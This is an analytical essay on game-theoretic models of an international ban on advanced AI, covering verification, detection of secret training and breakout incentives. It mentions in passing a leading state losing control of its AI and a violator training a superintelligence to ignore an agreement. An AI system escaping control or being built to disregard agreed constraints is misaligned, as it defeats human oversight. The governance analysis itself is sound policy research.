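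*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion model by the same economists, makes stopping irreversible. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. When the firms cannot observe each other perfectly, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favor pacing. Faster safety progress helps because it lets pacing firms grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. An indefinite ban loses this benefit because it allows no growth in general capability, so it resembles the model with g close to zero. With a constant hazard and the values above, the cutoffs rise toward 1 and 2 as g falls to zero. A hazard of 0.9, which is enough to sustain restraint when safety progresses at half the speed of racing,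 would then be too low.

On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster. They note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society. A government presumably counts some of that harm.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms respond to each other's past conduct, as in a grim trigger. As long as the danger isn't so great that the threat to race stops being credible, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to a joint race at every level of capability the firms will reach. In the running example, the condition is that C be at least as large as R. T doesn't enter the condition because each firm sees the other's speed and reacts at once, so a cheater never benefits from a lead. Patience matters only because it affects how the firms compare pacing with racing.

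Some more elaborate agreements are less safe. For certain values in the middle range, the firms can do better by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. An agreement can therefore be stable and good for its members but still expose everyone to disaster.

### The cost of a delay

The least realistic assumption behind this result is that rivals react instantly, since companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, during which a firm's new capability is hidden from its rival and earns no profit. A firm that starts to race gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it never closes the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

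The firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff however far the race goes. With the values used above, plus a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3 (also from the paper's example), the maximum lag is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 units at a hazard of 0.9. One unit is the time in which a joint race multiplies each firm's profit by about 2.7. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to learn of each other's progress almost immediately, but they can tolerate a longer delay if they see a greater danger.

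Slow detection matters far less in the ordinary repeated game. In the running example with δ at 0.9, A would still keep the ban if B needed ten years to discover a violation, because the model assumes that the race would then begin on equal terms, as though A had learned nothing in the meantime. No government would believe that, so the thresholds of 0.32 and 0.37 are best read as minimum requirements, which rise the more of its lead a cheater keeps.

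Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest embedding outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. On-site inspectors under a treaty would serve the same purpose between states by shortening the time a violator has to build a lead.

### What people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

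The theory allows both restraint and racing, so economists have run experiments to see which one people choose. In a typical experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a random draw decides whether they play another. The chance of another round serves as δ. When the game ends, each person starts a new one, usually with a different partner.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from many such experiments. A 2016 working version covers 15 papers, 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Part of it compares games in which δ is high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with games in which δ is too low. The figures are the percentages of participants who cooperated in the first round.

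| | δ too low | δ high enough |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 34 | 51 |
| Seventh repeated game | 14 | 49 |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 17 | 53 |

The threshold matters, especially once people have experience. When cooperation cannot last in theory, most people stop trying to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found the same in an earlier experiment and concluded that cooperation survives experience only if it is a possible equilibrium. But being above the threshold is far from enough, since about half of the players still defect at the start. In three sets of games with δ at 0.875, all well above the threshold, first-round cooperation by the seventh game was 86 percent in one and 30 and 35 percent in the others.

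Much of this variation has to do with S, which doesn't appear in the grim-trigger condition at all. A player who isn't sure that the other will cooperate has to consider how much it would lose by being the only one to do so. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use a stricter test, called risk dominance. It asks whether grim trigger is still the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every time. In the notation used here, the condition is

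δ ≥ (T − C + R − S)/(T − S)

For the running example this gives 1.1/2.6, or 0.42. In games that passed this test, first-round cooperation reached 63 percent by the fifteenth game, compared with 20 percent in games that failed it. But cooperation stayed low in some games that passed. It was reliably high only where players could be quite pessimistic about their partners and still do better by cooperating.

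By this measure, the running example looks strong if governments are patient. With δ at 0.9, a state does better by starting with restraint if it sees at least a 3 percent chance that its rival will follow grim trigger rather than race. The required chance rises to 33 percent with δ at 0.5, and to 79 percent with δ at 0.35, which is just above the grim-trigger threshold.

These results are harder to apply to a treaty because cooperation depends partly on the players' experience. For payoffs fairly close to those of the running example and a δ of about 0.9, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that 62 percent of people cooperate at the start of their first repeated game and 81 percent at the start of their fifteenth. If two newcomers choose independently, both cooperate at the start only about 38 percent of the time. The United States and China would be playing for the first time, with no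 earlier games against other rivals to learn from.

Governments also have the advantage of being able to talk to each other, which strangers in a laboratory usually cannot do. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, ran an experiment in which players could exchange messages. Promises to cooperate helped, but credible threats to punish cheating, made before play began, helped most. The chance to renegotiate also made cooperation easier, although some theories predict that it should undermine the threat of punishment. The players had only small sums at stake, far less than a government deciding whether to forgive a secret AI program. Still, the results are a reason to state a treaty's penalties in advance rather than settle them after a violation.

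## What if a single breakout decides the contest?

A treaty penalty deters violations only if someone can still impose it after a violation. The endless race and the year of penance both depend on B keeping its power to respond after A's violation. The main objection to relying on the folk theorem is that a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden resumption of banned development, might win the contest before B can respond.

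### The limits of patience

Suppose A breaks the ban and gets T in the first year, as before. By the end of that year A has won outright with probability q, and then earns W every year. Otherwise B catches up and the two race forever, at R a year. Breaking the ban is then worth

T + δ[qW + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ)

Keeping it is worth C/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives the condition for A to comply:

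C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qW + (1 − q)R]

With q at zero this is the grim-trigger condition again. As δ approaches 1, the first year's gain stops mattering and the condition becomes

q ≤ (C − R)/(W − R)

If q is above this limit, no amount of patience will keep A in the ban, because a more patient government cares more about both the years of punishment and the years of victory.

The table shows the highest q at which A still complies.

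| Winner's yearly payoff (W) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the winner keeps receiving a lone violator's payoff. By Gan's arithmetic, a winner with all the control and no further cost or danger would get 5. A payoff of 10 requires gains other than control, such as fast economic growth that nobody has under the ban.

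Forgiving punishments deter a breakout much less well, because A loses little if it fails and can try again later. With δ at 0.9 and W at 3.2, one year of penance followed by a return to the ban deters A only if q is at most 0.13. With W at 10, the limit is about 0.015. The penalties that are easiest to keep up after a violation are therefore the least useful against a gamble on outright victory.

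A trust dilemma offers little extra protection, because T drops out of the condition when governments are patient. It helps only if the danger that makes a lone race unattractive also lowers W or q.

### When the danger is shared

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger will not stop players in a race from gambling on deployment. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy general AI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both.

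In a simplified version, let V be the prize, p the chance of ruin and D each player's loss from ruin. The first to deploy expects (1 − p)V − pD and the other expects −pD. The advantage of going first is (1 − p)V, which doesn't depend on D, so a worse catastrophe gives neither player a reason to wait, however patient they are. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a larger D makes the expected value negative in more cases without changing anyone's choice. Tan also expects that smaller disasters wouldn't slow the race, since the prize would still be there.

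The size of the catastrophe, D, cancels only if the rival will deploy whenever the other player waits. Tan states that the model describes a race already under way, unlike the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose their pace beforehand. A state inside a working ban compares (1 − p)V − pD with C, so D matters. Tan's result is more worrying for a ban that has started to fail, because if A suspects that B has begun a breakout, A has reason to hurry too, however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

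Tan finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability at the breakout stage, and proposes sharing the winner's gains to reduce that instability. Sharing would lower W, but a state that has won outright may see no need to honor its promise to share.

### Why repetition can make things worse

Repeating the game doesn't help in Root's models either, and it worsens the competition, as do destabilizing weapons and preemptive strikes. In the first game, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the United States and China sabotage each other.

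The amended condition may explain why the finding on repetition seems to contradict the folk theorem. If a victory brings benefits in every later round, a longer future makes winning more valuable as well as making punishment worse. The chance of a preemptive strike adds pressure to act early, because a state that waits may lose the means to respond.

The accumulating risks that restore cooperation in Root's last model include misuse, loss of control and proliferation. The running example can show why accumulation might matter. Its payoffs include the chance of catastrophe within each year, but the next year begins as if no catastrophe had happened. Suppose instead that every year after a breakout, whether A has won or both are racing, carries a 10 percent chance that all payoffs stop for good, while the ban carries no such risk. With W at 10 and δ at 0.9, the highest tolerable q rises from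 0.16 to 0.40. With δ at 0.95, it rises to 0.68. Patience helps again because a patient government loses more if the future is cut short.

This works only if winning doesn't end the danger. A government might believe victory would make it safe, since no rival would be left to hurry it. The limits in the table still apply to that government.

### Could anyone win outright?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether building general AI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. A state with very advanced AI might defeat one with today's systems, but not one that is only slightly behind. If capability comes in many small steps, they write, a state might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15 to dominate it. It would probably also need to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent,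 and slow progress in robotics could delay the weapons for doing so.

Such a lead would be hard to build and to keep. Rivals can steal a model or train their own system on its answers. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, the AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, which is too low to stop a determined, well-funded state. Rivals could also attack the data centers. Very rapid self-improvement might create a large lead, but the leading state could lose control of its AI, a danger Katzke and Futerman describe, and it would then not have won the contest.

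Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone in their example from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual restraint. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size. A tie is still a weak basis for a treaty, because a government that values winning slightly more would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Their argument also fits an open race better than a ban. A state running its own large projects can use a stolen model quickly. Under a ban, a state may have stopped training large systems years ago, and it can't steal from a project it doesn't know about.

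*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives reasons to expect the opposite outcome. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, because better systems would speed up the development of their successors. Chip production and algorithms both have room to improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects while turning its lead into economic and military power.

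Neither side can settle the matter with past cases, and Rendall and colleagues think the effect of general AI on international relations is very hard to predict. For a treaty, each government's estimate of q matters as much as the true value. If W is 10, a government that saw a one-in-five chance of outright victory would already be tempted to break the ban.

### Agreements that leave a cheater little head start

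The design of an agreement can also reduce the advantage of cheating first. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study agreements built on AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor. The processor can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, or block some uses.

In their model, an agreement between two blocs is worth 1 to each. If one bloc cheats and the other finds out, both race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both. Losing and catastrophe are each worth 0. Let u be the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe and w the first cheater's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Neither bloc gains by cheating if

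u(1 − d)w < 1

With u at 1.5 and d at 0.1, the agreement is stable if w is below 0.74. An even race puts w at 0.5, so the agreement can hold even if a cheater has about a 48 percent chance of winning before its rival can respond and even odds after that. The result depends heavily on u. If u is 2, w must stay below 0.56, although raising d, the chance of catastrophe, to one in three would lift that limit to 0.75. Aarne and Petrie state that cheating never pays if d exceeds 1/u, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/u. In their main example, where u is 1.5, this lowers the threshold to one-third rather than two-thirds, which favors stability.

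The paper acknowledges that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. This makes losing the race less of a deterrent to cheating. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on w in the paper's main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two designs:

- Under a verification-based agreement, the chips prove compliance but don't prevent violations. Any state can leave suddenly, and so can its rivals once they notice, which keeps w near 0.5.
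- Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips refuse forbidden computations, and changing the rules takes signatures from all or most members. Nobody can simply walk out, but a state that secretly finds a way around the rules can race while its rivals' chips remain locked. This could push w far above 0.5.

The agreement with the weaker lock may therefore be the more stable one. But every member keeps a large stock of usable chips, so a collapse could start an extremely fast race. The prospect of that race may discourage cheating, though the race would also make a collapse more dangerous.

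Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breakout that could succeed before anyone reacts. With near-real-time verification, such a breakout would have to be decisive within perhaps hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. If it became plausible, the locked chips would be safer. MIRI's draft is closer to the verification-based design, because inspectors would watch chips that a government could physically take back. Its stability would depend on how quickly the other side noticed a breakout and whether that side could restart in time. Gan's paper gives a test for whether a threat to restart is credible.

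### Sabotage in place of a race

If it would be too late to respond by racing, rivals could try to stop the breakout itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The methods range from covert tampering and cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives the example of the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and predicts that Chinese or Russian leaders would do the same if an American monopoly were near.

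Sabotage lowers q directly, unlike the threat of a race. Suppose a breakout would win half the time if B did nothing. With W at 10 and δ at 0.9, B's sabotage would have to stop just over two-thirds of those victories for A to prefer complying. B also has a clear motive to act, since it might lose its independence if it waited.

A RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that moved fast enough could also reach superintelligence before its rival attacked and then prevent the strike.

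Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the protection would be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state advance without large data centers, leaving few targets to attack. States would also harden their projects against cyberattacks and tampering, perhaps until missiles were the only option. One side might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think sabotage deserves study, because an open race also raises the risk of nuclear war and a delay would give safety research more time.

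A ban would answer some of these objections. A legal limit on training would define what counts as a breakout, and inspections would supply better evidence than spying alone. If declared chips sit in known facilities, an attacker might need to hit only a few secret sites instead of hundreds. But those sites would be the hardest to find, and governments that disagreed about the evidence could still end up at war. In Root's opening game, mutual sabotage is also the bad outcome that cooperation avoids. Hendrycks and colleagues need the threat of sabotage to be so convincing that states rarely have to carry it out.

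Two other proposals try to make a breakout less rewarding without attacking it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to build resilience and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Under a ban, these defenses would lower q, though Frelinger and Mueller don't propose them as a way to restrict AI. However, work on countermeasures could look to a rival like preparation for a breakout.

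Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, notes that a state that cheats gains enormously if the resulting system works roughly as hoped. He proposes that states publicly agree to punish a violator by more than it gained, partly to instruct any future superintelligence how to remedy the violation that created it. The violator could then be punished even after winning outright. But the violator would train the system, and would have a strong incentive to make it ignore the agreement.

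## How well must cheating be detected?

The threat of a race, a penance or sabotage deters a state only if its rival would notice a violation. Inspectors may miss a violation, find it too late for a response to matter, or raise a false alarm when nobody has cheated. Reducing one of these errors often makes another worse. A government that acts on weaker evidence misses fewer violations but accuses innocent rivals more often.

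### Why states would punish even a false alarm

It would not work for states to ignore an alarm they believe to be false. Green and Porter (1984) show why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. They study a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and demand varies in ways that nobody observes directly. A low price may mean that a member has overproduced, or only that customers bought less.

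The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, every firm produces as much as it would without a cartel. After a fixed time they all return to restricting output.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. When the price drops, they all know that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't respond to low prices, any firm could overproduce without consequence and the cartel would collapse. A firm also wouldn't gain by sitting out the price war alone. Green and Porter conclude that recurring price wars can be part of a working cartel, whereas economists had usually seen them as failed attempts to form one. By the same logic, a ban that occasionally breaks down and recovers may be working as well as its monitoring allows.

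In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best agreement such a cartel could make. According to Pearce's 1992 account, the firms should respond to each signal by restarting the best equilibrium or beginning the worst one. Punishing a wider range of signals more mildly works less well, because the added signals are less reliable at distinguishing cheating from compliance. For a treaty, this favors severe penalties that only strong evidence can trigger.

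These models assume that every state sees the same signal. If each state instead relies on its own spies, neither knows what the other has seen, and B may mistake A's punishment for an unprovoked violation. Inspectors who report to both governments reduce this problem by giving them the same evidence.

### How much detection is enough

Let p be the chance that a year of cheating sets off an alarm, and f the chance of an alarm in a year when both states comply. The states keep the ban until the first alarm and then race forever.

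Let V be what the ban is worth to a state before any alarm. The state gets C this year. The ban then continues with probability 1 − f, and otherwise an endless race begins:

V = C + δ[(1 − f)V + fR/(1 − δ)]

Subtracting the value of an endless race from both sides gives the amount that a state loses when an alarm sounds:

V − R/(1 − δ) = (C − R)/(1 − δ(1 − f))

By cheating for a year, a state gains T − C and raises its chance of this loss from f to p. The loss comes a year later, so the state does at least as well by complying if

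T − C ≤ δ(p − f)(C − R)/(1 − δ(1 − f))

With δ at 0.9, p at 0.3 and f at 0.05, the right side is about 2.3, which exceeds the temptation of 0.7, so the ban holds even though inspectors miss 70 percent of violations in any given year. However, a false alarm ends the ban after 20 years on average, and has a 40 percent chance of ending it within ten. The table shows how false alarms change the result when δ is 0.9.

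| Yearly chance of a false alarm (f) | Lowest p that deters cheating | Average life of the ban | Value of the ban to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | No end | 25.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 100 years | 23.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 20 years | 20.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 years | 17.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 5 years | 15.4 |

False alarms weaken deterrence because complying protects a state less from punishment, and because the ban will probably end soon anyway, which leaves the state with less to lose by cheating. Impatience raises the required chance of detection much more than false alarms do. With δ at 0.5 and f at 0.05, inspectors would need a 54 percent chance of catching a violation within the year.

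The first row of the table matches a result in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), which allows any number of players but no false alarms. A November 2026 version gives a computer-checked proof that the trigger arrangement works exactly when T − C ≤ δp(C − R)/(1 − δ). If this condition fails, no other arrangement based on public signals can sustain permanent cooperation either, unless the others can push a violator's payoff below what it would get in a race.

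Dasdan first concluded that failures of cooperation in AI development would persist, but in the revised paper he calls this a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the discount factors or the chances of detection. In the running example, the condition fails for a patient government only if the chance of discovering a violation is below about one in twenty each year. Pessimism about a ban therefore needs another reason, which may be that violations are detected too late.

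### Catching a violation in time

The thresholds in the table, like the earlier ones, are low because they assume a race on equal terms. If a breakout can win the race outright, inspectors must detect it before it succeeds.

In the previous section, a government with δ at 0.9 that valued victory at 10 a year complied only if its chance of winning was at most 0.16. Suppose a breakout takes a year and succeeds unless inspectors catch it first. To deter that government, inspectors must catch at least 84 percent of breakouts in time. If the ban also has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the required rate rises to 90 percent, because complying is worth less when the ban may soon collapse. Even if victory brings only 3.2 a year, inspectors must catch 35 percent of breakouts without false alarms and 59 percent with them.

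A yearly detection rate means little unless we also know how long the project takes. If inspectors have a steady 30 percent chance of catching a project each year, they catch a three-year project before it finishes about 66 percent of the time, but a six-month project only about 16 percent of the time. The hidden lag in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has a similar effect, since firms that see only moderate danger can tolerate very little lag.

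### Shorter punishments and inspections before retaliation

States can limit the harm from false alarms by making the punishment temporary. With δ at 0.9, p at 0.3 and f at 0.05, a three-year race after each alarm is long enough to deter cheating, but a two-year race is too short. With three-year races, the states average 20 years of restraint between races, and the ban is worth 23.4 to each state, compared with 20.3 when the punishment is permanent. These figures understate the harm from a mistaken race, because the running example leaves out the later years that a catastrophe would destroy.

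A treaty can also punish only the suspect. Green and Porter's firms share one market price, so they cannot single out a cheater, whereas inspectors know whose territory they are on. Suppose the 5 percent chance of a false alarm is split equally between the two states, and the accused state pauses for two years while its rival advances. This deters cheating, and the ban is worth 24.5 to each state, since the rival gains part of what the accused loses. An innocent state has as much reason as a guilty one to accept the pause, though giving up chips or trade benefits would again be a safer penalty.

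The states could instead respond to an alarm with an inspection and retaliate only if inspectors confirm a violation. Suppose inspectors confirm 80 percent of real violations and wrongly confirm 10 percent of false alarms. The chance that cheating leads to punishment falls from 0.3 to 0.24, and the chance that compliance does falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The right side of the condition rises from 2.3 to 3.0, so deterrence improves even though more cheaters escape, and the ban lasts 200 years on average instead of 20. A quick breakout could still succeed before inspectors arrived, and states would have to treat a refusal to admit them as a confirmed violation.

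Governments have found it hard to agree on such inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to check some signals on site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

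The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests this right as a model for AI, but notes that no state has ever used it.

### When faster news makes stopping harder

States that stop also need their rivals to notice. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, the model in which stopping is permanent, a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, racing forever is an equilibrium, although the firms may also stop in other equilibria. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The extra time they spend racing, each waiting for the other, shrinks toward zero as the delay gets shorter.

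In one example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Stopping first is worthwhile as long as news of the stop takes less than 15 units on average to reach the rival. At that limit, the news has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving before the disaster, but that is better than continuing a race that is almost certain to end in disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival will never stop. Suppose each sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop:

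| Average delay before the rival learns of a stop | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| 3 units | Both can stop at once, though racing forever is also an equilibrium |
| 1 unit | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 0.5 units | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Faster news of a rival's actions at first makes a joint stop harder to achieve, because it makes waiting less risky. A firm that is supposed to stop at the same moment as its rival can race on a little longer to see whether the rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. Only when the news is faster still can a firm stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon enough.

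In this example, faster news destroys cooperation only if each firm sees roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Unlike the firms, states under a ban could also restart their programs, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that a threat to restart could help sustain an early stop. But a ban that requires both sides to halt on the same day would still depend on the kind of coordination that partial transparency can undermine.

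### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states usually refuse unrestricted inspections, which would make cheating easier to detect, because inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying.

In their model, B can arm secretly, and A can respond by arming or going to war. B can accept monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. A deal therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

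If inspections gave A no military advantage, the states could always reach a deal, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than without the deal, while both would save the cost of an arms race. This result is more hopeful than the earlier ones on decisive breakouts, but it depends on conditions that AI may not meet. In the model, arming takes many short periods and costs money, whereas AI development may earn money as it goes. The model also has no false alarms.

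Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations:

- After the Gulf War, the United States could not tell from spying alone whether Iraq was rebuilding its banned weapons. Iraq suspended its programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that Washington would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 war.
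- Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered large warships, which governments could count by espionage.
- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in rare cases where they thought little else would be exposed, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

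These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the failure to limit the arms races came from fear of exposure. The pattern across the cases does support the theory, since rivals reached agreements where outside monitoring was good enough or inspections seemed safe.

Better technology may not remove the conflict. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley applies this to AI. Thousands of chips need power, cooling and networks, which makes a large cluster easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. But the same cluster may also serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. While checking for a forbidden training run, inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the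 bottlenecks are. Fear of such leaks leads governments to restrict access, and opponents of the treaty then use the resulting doubt about compliance to demand more.

Daley is discussing an agreement that lets development continue but requires large training runs to be declared. A ban could ease the problem for the chips it shuts down, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without seeing what it previously ran. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that switching off all AI computing could be very costly, since some of it may support critical services. Chips that keep running permitted systems would still need monitoring.

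### What inspectors could find at declared sites

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable today, though inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous coverage. The strictest forms of auditing, which aim to expose active deception, are not yet feasible.

A power meter could fill some of the gaps between visits. Training makes a cluster's electricity use rise and fall regularly, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter, outside the operator's control, on a facility's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, their method detected at least 96 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a full day, it detected at least 87 percent of runs that the operator had tried to disguise, with a false-alarm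 rate of 0.1 percent.

Even at that rate, inspectors who repeated the daylong test every day at a single site would get at least one false alarm in about 31 percent of years, if the results were independent. If any such alarm triggered a permanent race, the treaty would last only about three years on average. An alarm is much more useful as a reason to send inspectors than as a reason to end the treaty. Kimpson and colleagues caution that other work with a similar rhythm can set off the meter, and they have not yet tested the method on measurements from a real facility.

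Other designs are meant to record what a cluster does without exposing its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides can trust later checks. The paper does not address chips that a state has never declared.

### What remains hard to find

According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, undeclared chips are the larger problem. They expect that governments could control known chips, by cutting their power if necessary, and could track new ones because only a few companies make the essential parts. If tracking works, a secret stockpile could not grow, so governments would search for hidden chips mainly at the start of an agreement.

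Such a stockpile could be missing from public records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Facilities with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if no one tries to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state does try to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

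*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers methods meant to work even against states determined to hide violations, but only for projects that use thousands of chips for months. MIRI's draft treaty sets limits well below that scale. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a facility with 10,000 of them would exceed the draft's limit for a single training run in about three days.

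These assessments do not yield a value of p for a whole treaty. A yearly detection chance of perhaps 13 percent, enough to deter an ordinary violation, looks achievable for large projects. Deterring a breakout that could win within a year takes 84 or 90 percent, and there is no comparable evidence that monitors could reach that level against a state that hides its chips well. Detection also gets harder as better algorithms let smaller facilities do more, and the cost of adequate monitoring rises in Gan's model too.

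A ban on research would slow that trend, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it. Scher lists 28 possible enforcement methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated review of code. About half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers would also need bigger tests, which are easier to spot.

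Probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. AI systems are taking over more of this work. They are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal objections.

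## What happens as breaking out gets faster and more tempting?

Better algorithms help a state hide a violation. They can also increase what the violator gains and shorten the time it needs. The calculations so far hold T, C, R and S constant from year to year, but an indefinite ban has to last while those values change.

If t marks the year, the threat of a permanent race keeps a state in the ban only if

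Tₜ − Cₜ ≤ δ(Cₜ₊₁ − Rₜ₊₁) + δ²(Cₜ₊₂ − Rₜ₊₂) + …

The left side is the temptation to break out this year, and the right side is the discounted sum of what the state later gains from restraint rather than a race. The condition must hold every year, because if it fails in even one year, that is enough to start the race. With fixed payoffs, this is the grim-trigger condition again.

### When the prize is unusually large

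Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied this problem in cartels ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). Firms in their model see demand before they set prices, unlike Green and Porter's firms, which never observe it. The temptation to cheat is often greatest in a boom, because a firm that undercuts the others wins a large market at once and is punished later, when demand may be back to normal.

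The cartel's best response is to lower its price during a boom. The members then have less to gain by undercutting one another, so each again prefers to comply. Rotemberg and Saloner found this pattern consistent with evidence from American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices. A later test on manufacturing industries, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, though prices in high-margin industries tended to move against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

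In the running example with δ at 0.9, the right side of the condition is 13.5, the value of gaining 1.5 every year from next year on. If a breakthrough raised the temptation to 15 for one year, A would break the ban that year, even if the temptation fell back to 0.7 the next.

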